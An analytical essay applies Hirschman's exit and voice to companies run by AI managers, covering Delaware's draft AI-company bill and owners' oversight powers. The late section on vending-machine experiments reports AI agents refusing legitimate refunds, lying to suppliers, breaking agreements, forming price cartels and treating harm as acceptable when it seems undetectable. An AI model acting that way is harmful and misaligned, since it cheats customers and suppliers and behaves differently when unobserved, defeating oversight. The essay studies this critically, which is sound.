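# Exit and voice as ways of steering organizations run by AI

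## Leaving and speaking up: the two ways of influencing an organization

Exit and voice are two ways people respond to an organization that displeases them. Exit means ending or refusing a relationship with the organization, as when a customer switches supplier, a shareholder sells or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organization while staying in a relationship with it, through complaints, votes, appointments, vetoes or lawsuits. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the two concepts in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and scholars have since applied them to schools, governments, marriages and companies.

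Hirschman assumed that people ran the organizations he described. These people opened the angry letters, worried about falling sales and feared for their own jobs. An AI manager is an AI system that makes an organization's main operating decisions without a person approving each one. An organization is AI-controlled, whoever legally owns it, to the extent that one or more AI managers make its main decisions. Whether exit and voice still work on such an organization depends on why they worked on organizations run by people.

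### Why firms decline and how they recover

Hirschman assumed that firms have slack, meaning people, equipment and money that they could use better than they do. Slack lets a firm get worse for a while without collapsing, and it also makes the decline reversible. A bakery whose bread is bad because the owner stopped paying attention can bake good bread again next week, but complaints will not help much if the bread is bad because the price of flour doubled. The economics that Hirschman argued against assumed that every surviving firm already runs about as well as it can. It took little interest in whether a failing firm recovers, because a better firm would take over its customers and workers with little loss to society.

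When some customers exit, sales fall and managers look for the cause. If nobody leaves, managers get no warning, and if everybody leaves at once, the firm goes bankrupt before it can fix anything. Hirschman therefore favored a mix of alert customers, who leave quickly, and inert ones, who keep revenue coming in while management fixes the problem. Discipline is a change in conduct that happens because people leave or because management expects them to.

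Hirschman defines voice as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping from it. People can petition the managers directly, appeal to a higher authority that can replace the managers, or protest in public. Voice can also go too far, when protesters harass managers so much that the managers have no time left to fix anything.

Loyalty is a special attachment to an organization. It is not a further way of responding. It tilts the choice between leaving and speaking up, because a loyal member stays longer than cold calculation would recommend and, having stayed, has more reason to try to put things right. (Exit and voice also act on each other directly, since a believable threat to leave can give a complaint more force.)

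The book treated exit as easy, unless loyalty got in the way, and voice as burdensome. Hirschman later decided that this was too simple. In a follow-up essay with the same title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980; first published in 1974), he recalled the American protests of 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University. The protesters did not find taking part a chore, and for some it was the reward. He also conceded that exit can be costly even without loyalty, because a firm that has spent time and money teaching a specialized supplier its needs must do so again if it switches.

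The essay's most useful point for AI-run firms is that a complaint can explain a problem in detail, while a customer who just leaves explains nothing. Departures can even fail to show that anyone is unhappy. Suppose three equally bad delivery firms each lose a tenth of their customers every month and gain the same number from the other two. Sales stay flat at all three, even though every customer is dissatisfied. Hirschman thought voice mattered most where the producer, too, does not yet know what good service looks like, as in day care for small children. An AI-run business plausibly fits that description, at least while everybody is still learning what can go wrong.

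### Who can leave and who can speak

Five groups have dealings with a company that they could end or use.

| Group | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Stop buying or switch to a rival | Complain, organize a protest, sue |
| Shareholders | Sell, or refuse to buy | Vote, question the board, sue |
| Lenders | Decline to renew a loan, or sell the debt | Write conditions into the loan and enforce them |
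| Employees | Resign, or turn down a job | Object internally, bargain through a union, report to a regulator |
| The state | End a contract or a subsidy | Make rules, prosecute, use a veto |

The groups differ in how much influence they have and when they can use it. A lender has the most influence when the borrower needs new money, and very little the day after paying out a ten-year loan. Employees usually learn of a problem before outsiders do. The state has weak exit, because a company it stops buying from is still on its territory. However, the state can back its voice with the force of law.

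*Exit vs. Voice*, by the economists Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, counts both customer boycotts and selling shares on principle as exit, and contrasts them with shareholder voting, which is voice. The paper cites a figure that 38% of Americans are currently boycotting at least one company, but this doesn't show how many companies changed anything as a result.

For a long time, exit was almost the only response among shareholders, who followed the "Wall Street rule" of selling if they disliked the management. Hirschman saw this change around 1970, when citizens' groups launched "Campaign G.M." against General Motors and won support from students and faculty. Universities that owned shares in large companies set up committees and generally became more active at shareholder meetings. *The Ethical Investor*, a book that grew out of discussions at Yale, recommended selling only after voice had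 failed. The change was limited to pollution and racial discrimination, and most investors still sold over ordinary questions of profit.

### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a slice of the ownership of a company. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles of corporate governance that many governments use as a reference. The business school Frankfurt School (2022) quoted a draft of the revised text in its response to a public consultation, and the draft gives a handy list of what a shareholder should be able to do:

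- register ownership securely
- transfer the shares
- get relevant information about the company regularly and on time
- take part and vote in general meetings
- elect and remove members of the board
- share in the profits.

Shareholders can exit by transferring their shares, and their voice consists of the rights to information, to vote and to choose the board. They usually use exit or voice because they have a share in the profits.

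The list does not include running the company, which surprises many shareholders. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of America's big companies, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Every American state has a similar rule. Open Casebook, a free online textbook for law students, says that shareholders do not own and run the business, though people like to think they do.

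A shareholder who wants a company to use different delivery vans cannot make the company buy them. The shareholder can only vote for directors, who can instruct or replace the managers, who can buy the vans. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, according to Delaware's guide to its company law, and some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's. For most other decisions, courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, so a shareholder who merely thinks the board made a poor choice will usually lose in court.

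Control rights are the legal powers to decide for a firm, or to choose and remove those who decide. They need not be proportional to ownership. Usually each share carries one vote, but some companies issue a class of shares with many votes each, and a founder who keeps those can outvote everyone else while owning a minority of the company. Broccardo and colleagues cite Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, as a company where outside shareholders cannot win a vote. At a privately held company such as Koch Industries, outsiders have no shares to vote with.

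### The four links of steering

Plenty of people leave companies and plenty complain, and often nothing happens. Steering means causing an organization to change its conduct in a direction that someone outside its management has chosen. For that to succeed, four things have to happen in order:

1. Noticing: someone sees that there is a fault.
2. Delivery: the message reaches somebody, or some system, with the power to decide.
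3. Motive: that decision-maker has a reason or an obligation to act.
4. Execution: the organization actually carries out the change.

The chain fails if any link fails. Even a perfect complaints system is useless if the decision-maker loses nothing by ignoring complaints. A board's anger also has no effect if its orders don't change what happens in the warehouse.

A dispute between OpenAI, a company run by people, and some of its customers shows the links at work. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and put it back after users objected. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT anyway, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts from the #keep4o protest. Noticing was easy in August because the model had vanished from the menu, and delivery was easy because the protest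 was public and loud. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work across and preferred the older model's conversational style. By February the company had heard the message, but users had no way to give it a strong enough motive to keep the model, or to oblige it to do so.

They had no vote, and many felt they could not leave either. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another study of the same protest, argues that users turned to collective pressure because they felt they had no exit. They relied on ChatGPT for work and study, and some thought their AI companion could exist only there. Neither study can show what most ChatGPT users wanted. Wu's posts come from people who chose to use a protest hashtag, so they leave out users who were happy with GPT-5 and stayed silent.

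The same episode had a fault much harder to notice. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Wu points out that users generally cannot see such settings and have to guess at them from the replies. Users who do not know that the service has changed cannot complain about the change or leave because of it.

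On delivery, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) helpfully define feedback in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* as information about the results of a system's actions that can then serve as an input to its future actions. By that definition, a complaint in an inbox that no decision-maker checks is not feedback. They want the people who build or run an AI system to ask whether those it affects can withdraw fully, what they risk by doing so, whether a competing system exists and what happens to their data afterward. On voice, the questions are whether people have a clear channel for proposals, whether anyone considers and tests the proposals, and whether people hear back. These are good questions, but nearly all of them are about noticing and delivery, and a company could answer every one well and still do as it liked.

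*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, argues that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but lack the leverage to do it, and that the companies could restrain themselves but have no interest in doing so where it would cost them profit. That seems right about one user acting alone, but it is too strong as a general rule. When enough users complained together in August 2025, they got their model back for six months.

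### Three faults and the signals they send

Whether anyone notices a fault, and whom they tell, depends on who is harmed. It therefore helps to distinguish worse service to customers, waste of the owners' money, and harm to outsiders.

Hirschman's book applies best to cases where service gets worse. When parcels arrive late, for example, the people harmed are the paying customers. Their departures show up in the sales figures, which management watches, and those who complain tell customer service what went wrong. In an AI-controlled firm, both signals may go straight to the AI manager without any person seeing them.

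Waste is different because customers may not mind it. A manager that sells deliveries below cost wastes the owners' money but pleases customers, so orders go up. The loss appears in the accounts, often months later, and shareholders and lenders are the people with a reason to read them. Shareholders sell, which can push down the share price, or vote against directors. Lenders ask for more interest. These signals reach the board and the finance department, but they reach an AI manager only if someone has arranged for it to take them into account.

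Harm to outsiders is an externality, an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. A pedestrian hit by a delivery van has no orders to cancel and no shares to sell or vote. The pedestrian can sue, go to the newspapers or ask the state to step in, so a court or regulator hears about the harm long before it affects the company's sales, if it ever does. Meanwhile, the company's other signals can be misleading. If the harm comes from cutting costs, prices fall, customers are pleased and profits rise, so everything the company measures looks better.

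Hirschman expected people to speak up about hazards. Customers stop buying a food that tastes bad, he wrote, but protest if it endangers their health. Similarly, an ugly car design leads to exit, while a safety defect leads to voice. However, his examples are mostly hazards to the buyer. When the danger is to strangers, somebody with a vote, a contract or legal authority has to find out about it and care about the people at risk.

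### A delivery company that drops a safety check

Suppose a company called Ferrow delivers parcels for 10 million customers, who also keep money in its app and use it to pay shops. An AI manager sets prices, plans routes, hires drivers and schedules maintenance. Legally, Ferrow is an ordinary company with a board of human directors and a million shareholders. Its ownership is dispersed, meaning spread across so many shareholders that none gains much by monitoring the company.

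Mechanics inspect the brakes of Ferrow's vans every night, which costs $40 million a year. Suppose the AI manager drops the inspections and the extra collisions do $100 million of harm a year, nearly all of it to a few hundred pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. The saving is worth $40 a year to the average shareholder if it all goes into profit, or $4 a year to the average customer if it all goes into lower prices. Society is $60 million a year worse off, but the customers who could cancel orders and the shareholders who could vote are slightly better off.

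At first almost nobody can notice, because the app looks the same and the parcels come on time. The mechanics know, and they can object or resign, but their objections go to the system that made the decision. Later the fault may also harm customers and owners, as worn vans break down, deliveries run late, and victims win lawsuits that cost the owners money.

Ferrow might also bring the inspection back without anyone steering it, if the AI manager calculates that breakdowns now cost more than brake checks. It would then drop the inspection again as soon as breakdowns cost less. Steering requires that Ferrow inspect its vans because someone outside the management wants it to, even in years when skipping the inspection would save money.

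## What it means for an AI to control an organization

Companies give AI systems very different amounts of power. In October 2025 Logitech's chief executive, Hanneke Faber, called for AI agents in every board meeting, and a month later Sam Altman said he wanted OpenAI to become the first big company run by an AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. Directors may still make every decision when an agent sits in on their meetings, but an AI that runs the company makes the decisions itself.

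### Four degrees of control

Ferrow's brake inspections can illustrate four degrees of AI control.

| Degree | Who decides whether to inspect the brakes | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The head of maintenance, after reading the AI's recommendation | Ignore the recommendation |
| Delegated work | A person sets the policy, and the AI books the mechanics | Change the policy or take the task back |
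| Supervised management | The AI manager | Find out, reverse the decision, replace the AI |
| Unsupervised management | The AI manager | Overrule it on paper, but not in practice |

AI controls Ferrow under either kind of management, but exit and voice are much more likely to work when an owner can still intervene. Under unsupervised management, a shareholder vote or a lost contract might alarm the board, but the board could do nothing about it.

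Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much control an AI has. According to the news site Spotlight Delaware, Patrick Callahan, who chairs a Delaware committee on AI, told a meeting in June 2026 that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. This is delegated work if people choose the trades and the agents place them, but it is closer to management if the agents choose the trades themselves.

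A company can also slide from supervised into unsupervised management without anyone deciding to make the change. Suppose Ferrow's last human dispatcher left three years ago. The board can still order engineers to switch off the AI manager, but parcels would then pile up in the warehouses until somebody relearned how to plan the routes. The board will therefore tolerate a lot from the AI manager before giving that order.

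### Formal and real authority

In their 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, the actual making of decisions. Ferrow's board always has formal authority over the brakes, but the AI manager has real authority as long as the board accepts its choices.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows why a sensible owner would accept a manager's recommendation. The two must choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. Each can put effort into studying the projects but may not learn which is best. If the owner learns, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, choosing at random would risk disaster, so she approves whatever an informed manager recommends. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing.

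Let E be the chance that the owner learns the answer, e the chance that the manager does, and α the chance that the manager's favorite project is also the best one for the owner. The owner gets her best project with probability

E + (1 − E) × e × α.

Suppose the manager is informed 90% of the time and shares the owner's preference 80% of the time. An owner who is informed about only one decision in twenty gets her best project about 73% of the time. If she is informed about half of them, she gets it 86% of the time, provided the manager works as hard as before. But a human manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to study the options. If the manager is then informed only half the time, the owner's figure drops to 70%. She would have done better to stay out, which is one reason bosses leave good subordinates alone.

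An AI manager has no obvious reason to slack off when its owner keeps overruling it. The owner of an AI-run firm could therefore supervise more closely than the owner of an ordinary one without making the manager work less hard. But she is limited by how much she can read, because an AI manager can make thousands of decisions a day. In the example above, an owner who stops checking altogether still gets her best project 72% of the time, barely worse than when she checked one decision in twenty, so it would be easy for her to stop.

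The model also leaves out everyone except the owner and the manager. When Ferrow's AI manager drops the brake inspections, it may be choosing what a profit-minded owner would have chosen. In that case, pedestrians would be no safer if the owner took back all the real authority.

### An AI-run shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, runs a small store in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), the store opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business an AI can manage by itself. The role of its AI agent, Luna, goes well beyond advice or delegated work, because Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the employees.

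The AI-run shop in San Francisco is probably an example of supervised management. An AI system is not a legal person, so a person or a company has to hold the lease, the bank account and the employment contracts, and whoever launched an experiment can usually end it. Shoppers can exit very easily because the city has other shops. The employees are in a stranger position because the manager they might complain about also hired them.

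Luna also writes monthly updates for the store's blog, so outsiders who rely on the blog get Luna's own account of its performance as manager. The owners of one small shop can check the shelves themselves, but nobody could check a company of Ferrow's size that way.

### Ways to put an AI in charge of a company

The law may already allow an AI to run a company without any human in charge. John Nay, who heads the AI compliance company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents it. He and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, repeat the point in a 2026 commentary for *Fortune*, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, and say that banning such companies would not work. If the essay is right, someone could set up an ordinary limited liability company, whose owners do not have to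 pay its debts, and leave an AI in charge of it, possibly without customers ever knowing.

Quinn notes that several states have instead recognized businesses governed through blockchain-based software. In these businesses, people who hold digital tokens typically vote, and the software carries out the result. Although the software does a lot of work, it has little discretion, so voice stays with the token holders.

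In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban proposed something looser, posting that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to his state's plans.

Delaware's plans are stricter than Cuban's post suggested. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft House bill dated June 2, would create a new kind of legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legally recognized manager. An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state exempts companies from some of its rules. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole sandbox could last up to 30 months.

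An AIC must have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. It must dissolve if it has none, and one AIC may not own another, so an AIC could not own itself or head a chain of AICs. But an ordinary limited liability company may own an AIC, and if Nay's reading of existing law is right, an AI could run that company too. A living person would still have to act as the owner's representative, though that person might do nothing except sign.

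### What Delaware's draft gives to whom

Most of the powers in the draft are forms of exit or voice, and most of them belong to the owner or the state.

| Power | Who has it | Exit or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the AI manager | Owner | Voice |
| Change the AI's structure, abilities and training | Owner | Voice |
| Rewrite the company's statement of purpose | Owner | Voice |
| Sell the whole company | Owner | Exit |
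| Dissolve the company | Owner | Exit |
| Ask a court to dissolve it for cause | Creditors, Secretary of State, Attorney General | Voice |
| Suspend the test and order the company dissolved | Secretary of State or a designee | Voice |
| Refuse to deal with the company | Customers and suppliers | Exit |
| Complain to the state, or sue | Customers and suppliers | Voice |

An AIC's owner may change the AI manager's structure, abilities and training at any time, whereas shareholders cannot directly make a human chief executive more careful. The owner has to amend the operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, only if the change makes the agreement's summary of the AI incorrect. For an owner who wants safer vans, this power could be a far stronger form of voice than a vote.

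An owner's power to change the AI that runs a business may be weaker in practice than it looks. Many businesses rent their AI models from a supplier, and they can usually change a model's instructions and tools but not how the supplier trained it. The owner also has to work out which change would fix a problem without causing another.

The draft gives the owner no express power to overrule individual decisions. The AI manager runs the business, and the operating agreement may not change that. But the owner can see every record the company keeps, and the manager must document each of its actions in a signed record, so an attentive owner should be able to find out about the brakes. The owner could then add a rule on nightly inspections to the operating agreement, which binds the AI and can be enforced by the owner. A clause requiring the owner's approval for everything would be more doubtful,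 because it might conflict with the rule that the AI manages the business.

### Can the owner remove the AI manager?

Surprisingly, the draft contains no express power to remove the manager. It defines the manager as the AI agent that the owner has designated, and it explains what happens if the company has no manager, but not how that might happen.

An owner could probably remove the AI manager whenever it wants to, even though the draft doesn't say so explicitly. A right to choose the manager suggests a right to choose again, and an owner that can rebuild the AI from top to bottom can turn it into a different manager without calling this removal. To join the sandbox, an applicant must also swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent at the end of the test, or earlier if the state steps in. The draft should still spell out the owner's power to remove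 the AI at any time, because the power is so important.

If the manager's post is empty, the owner must appoint a new AI agent within 30 days and run the business itself until then. The same deadline could apply if an AIC's supplier withdrew its model as abruptly as OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A firm like Ferrow might find 30 days of human management very hard if no human there had planned a route for years.

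The replacement must be another AI. If an AIC goes 30 days without an AI agent, creditors and state officials can ask a court to dissolve it. An owner who decides a person should run the company has to close the AIC and move the business somewhere else.

### Selling, closing and paying in

An owner who wants to leave may sell, but only the whole company and only to someone eligible to own it. The sale is void unless the parties amend the operating agreement and the public certificate that names the owner. The buyer takes on all the seller's obligations.

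This removes an awkward feature of ordinary share markets, where thousands of owners can each sell some shares without anyone having to take charge. An AIC always has one owner with the full set of powers. However, it has no share price to fall when investors lose confidence, and a sale may change only who owns it. The AI manager can keep skipping inspections under the new owner.

Dispersed ownership can also reappear one level up, because an AIC's owner may be a Delaware corporation with a million shareholders. If Ferrow put its vans into an AIC, Ferrow's shareholders would have to persuade its board to use the owner's powers over the AIC.

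Dissolving the company is also a form of exit, since it ends the owner's relationship with the company, but it ends the company's conduct as well. A court can order dissolution if the company lacks capital, breaks the law or strays outside its stated purpose, but may choose a milder remedy instead.

The capital rules give the owner a reason to care about the company's finances. An AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it. Whenever the company falls short, the owner must pay in more money, and a creditor can enforce this duty.

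Suppose the minimum is $1 million and an AIC with $3 million of assets loses a lawsuit for $10 million. To meet the test again it would need more than $11 million of assets, so its owner would apparently have to add over $8 million. This is in tension with the draft's rule that the owner is not liable for the company's debts. The draft does not settle whether an owner could avoid the payment by dissolving the company first. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins 2026) reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts whether the AIC would protect owners as intended, and on this reading of the capital rules she may well be right.

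### What everyone else gets

An AIC's customers and suppliers get much less. Before dealing with them, the company must tell them:

- who owns it, with contact details and a registration number
- that its owner has liability protection
- that Delaware does not endorse what it offers
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner
- how to complain to the sandbox's administrator or the Attorney General.

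They also learn that by going ahead they agree to take any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, so they can guess that an AI is in charge. They have no right to see how the AI makes its decisions. They can walk away before signing, and afterward they can complain or sue, but they have no vote and no right to a reply. These rules help with noticing and delivery, the first two links of steering, but do little for motive.

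Under the draft, an AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", a term defined to cover entities but not individuals. Read literally, this would bar an AIC from selling to individual consumers. Andon Market could not operate as an AIC, and Ferrow would lose its 10 million customers. It is hard to tell whether the drafters intended this, since Callahan defended the plan as a way to protect "ordinary Delawareans".

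Outsiders such as Ferrow's pedestrians receive no disclosures, but an applicant must describe the risks to the public before the state admits it to the sandbox, and anyone hurt can sue. Their best protection is the sandbox's administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a designee. The administrator may suspend a test at once and order the AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that its owner is doing something harmful to the state or its residents. Dropping brake inspections could qualify as harmful. This power is a strong form of voice, but it depends on the administrator finding out, so the draft requires periodic reports and prompt notice when something goes wrong.

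### The dispute over the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, and that without an accountable home in the United States they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. An AIC would give claimants a definite party to sue. The draft would help them by requiring every AIC to have a registered agent in Delaware to accept legal papers. Courts would also presume that the AI knew whatever it could derive from its training and intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, so a claimant would not have to prove what went on inside the software.

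This argument is strongest when the alternative is an anonymous agent. It is much weaker when the alternative is a known company using its own AI agent, because a victim can already sue that company and pursue all its assets. An AIC would put a smaller company between the victim and those assets. Known companies are also more likely to apply, since people who run anonymous agents to escape the courts are unlikely to apply to the Secretary of State. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox is the liability shield.

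The shield fails if the owner used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or knew or should have known that the company was acting outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover an owner who should have known that the law prohibited that sort of conduct. Even so, the law professor Andrew Baker called the shield too generous and too thinly justified, according to TechSpot, and Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Directors' and officers' insurance exists to cover human managers, and the D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for that industry.

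Nobody seems to know how far the exemptions would go. Applicants may ask to be exempted from any Delaware rule or licensing requirement, but the agency responsible for a rule can refuse. Callahan said the state would find out which rules were involved when people applied. When a reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do it.

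The other main objection is secrecy, which directly affects exit and voice. Records that applicants and participants submit to the sandbox's officials would not be public, and a participant could not tell the public about complaints against it that officials had shared with other agencies, unless the law required it. The sandbox's committee may publish results earlier, but it doesn't have to publish a report until the last test has ended. Meanwhile, a supplier deciding whether to trust an AIC could not look up what happened to earlier suppliers. Some secrecy is reasonable to protect trade secrets, but future customers need to see complaints.

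Critics also point to who benefits. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the *Fortune* commentary came from the official who would run the program and the founder of Norm Ai, the firm leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. Taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee that a new kind of entity would be a huge benefit to the state. The official with the power to shut down an AIC therefore also has a reason to want more of them, though that doesn't make the plan a bad one.

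On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. His committee announced in a news release that it was investigating the plan's potential for harm and its lack of transparency. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

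The bill was still a draft on November 19, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. It would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. They still have time to add a sentence on how an owner removes the manager.

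## Whether lost business restrains an AI manager

A common argument for leaving companies to the market is that a firm which treats its customers badly will lose them. If that also works on AI managers, nobody has to understand what goes on inside the software, because customers only have to judge the results. The argument has five premises:

1. Customers detect the fault.
2. They leave.
3. Revenue falls.
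4. The manager cares about revenue.
5. The manager corrects the fault instead of hiding it.

An AI manager "cares" about revenue here if what it tries to maximize includes revenue or something that depends on it, such as profit. All five premises must hold for lost business to get a fault corrected. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, about one fault in three would be corrected.

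### Late parcels, cheap deliveries and worn brakes

The premises apply to some faults much better than to others, as shown by three things the AI manager at Ferrow, the imaginary delivery company, might do wrong.

| Premise | Parcels arrive late | Deliveries sell below cost | Nobody inspects the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers detect the fault | Yes | They see only a low price | Rarely |
| They leave | Some do | No, and new ones arrive | Few have a reason to |
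| Revenue falls | Yes | It rises | Not because of the brakes |
| The manager cares about revenue | Gives it a reason to act | Makes the fault worse | Gives it no reason to act |
| The manager corrects the fault | If hiding it costs more | Customers never prompt it to | Customers never prompt it to |

The threat of leaving protects customers best against late parcels, as long as they can easily switch to a rival. Hirschman relied on alert customers to protect the inert ones. This works with a bakery, which can't bake good bread only for the people who are about to leave. But even with parcels, an AI manager that knows the habits of 10 million customers could deliver on time to those likely to leave and late to everyone else, so that hardly anybody would leave even though most of the service was bad.

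Customers have more trouble detecting problems when the product is advice. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, argue that many AI assistants have conflicts of interest that users can't see, such as steering them toward a particular seller. Disclosing the conflict may not help much, because companies can bury the notice in terms of use that few people read, or show so many notices that people dismiss them. They also think that assistants which put the user first could have a competitive advantage. Customers could then discipline companies by switching to loyal assistants, but only if they could distinguish them from assistants that merely sound loyal.

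Revenue can rise as waste grows. Suppose Ferrow charges $4 for a delivery that costs it $5, and orders rise from 100 million to 130 million a year. Revenue grows from $400 million to $520 million, while the annual loss grows from $100 million to $130 million. An AI manager that maximizes revenue would count this as a success. One that maximizes profit would raise the price, but in response to the accounts rather than to anything customers did.

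### Why harm to outsiders need not cost the firm a customer

Knowing about the brakes would not be enough to make customers leave Ferrow. Suppose every customer knows about the dropped inspections, and suppose the whole $40 million saving goes into lower prices, which saves each customer $4 a year.

The extra collisions do $100 million of harm, or about $10 for each customer's deliveries. Suppose, to make the case as favorable to discipline as possible, that all the victims are customers and that all 10 million customers face the same risk. A customer who cancels can still be hit by the vans that deliver to everybody else. She gives up $4 and reduces her own expected harm by a ten-millionth of $10, which is a ten-thousandth of a cent. If customers think only of themselves, they all stay, although each would be $6 a year better off if Ferrow inspected the brakes and charged them for it.

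In reality most of the victims have no dealings with Ferrow, so its customers have even less reason to leave. Some may leave anyway out of concern for other people. If Ferrow kept the $40 million as profit and earned $20 a year from each customer, 2 million customers, a fifth of the total, would have to leave before dropping the inspections became unprofitable. They would also have to make it clear that they left because of the brakes and would come back if Ferrow fixed them, or the AI manager might just cut prices instead.

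### AI agents with orders to make money

In several experiments, researchers have tested the last two premises by giving an AI agent a business and a profit goal and watching how it treats people. Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop in San Francisco, mostly uses simulated vending machines. In its standard test, as Epoch AI describes it in *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and some suppliers try to cheat it. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, and its score is averaged over five runs.

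In an "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location, so customers can easily buy from a rival. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, the instructions also include a threat to shut down agents that earn too little. These agents therefore have about as strong a reason to care about money as they could be given.

Refunds are the clearest test of whether an agent corrects a fault, because the customer has noticed the fault and complained, and the complaint has reached the agent that decides. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,000. According to Claude World, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year, because not paying for alleged faults had saved hundreds of dollars. A vending machine probably loses less business by cheating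 than a company like Ferrow would, since passersby who buy one drink may never have come back anyway.

Other agents behaved differently under the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid them all. GPT-5.5 also made more money than Opus 4.7 when they competed in the arena. This result is the best evidence here that an honest AI manager can survive in a market.

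But a dishonest model could also win. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated vending competition against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, lied to suppliers about rival offers and broke 11 agreements with its competitors.

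Dishonesty did not always raise earnings, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, although it still joined price cartels. The next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to suppliers again but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the arena.

The agents faced much the same market and had the same goal, yet some paid refunds and others didn't. That suggests a model's training affected its honesty more than its customers did. However, because these tests compared models rather than markets, a better test of whether lost business restrains a model would run the same model twice, once with customers who stop buying after a refused refund and once with customers who forget about it.

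The agents may have behaved differently because they knew nobody was real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But it also wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. If so, customers who watch an AI manager closely might only push it toward faults they can't see.

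### Cartels and losses

Customers also need a better seller to switch to. If all the sellers fix the same high price, a customer who leaves one pays just as much at the next. In simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12.

Cartels sometimes break up because a member undercuts the others for its own gain. In the July contest, where the machines bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, it then cut its own price to $2.14, so customers saved only one cent a bottle.

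Plain instructions helped customers more in another experiment. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximize profit charged $1.554 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the average fell about 5%, to $1.474. An owner or a regulator has to give such an instruction, so the lower price is an effect of voice.

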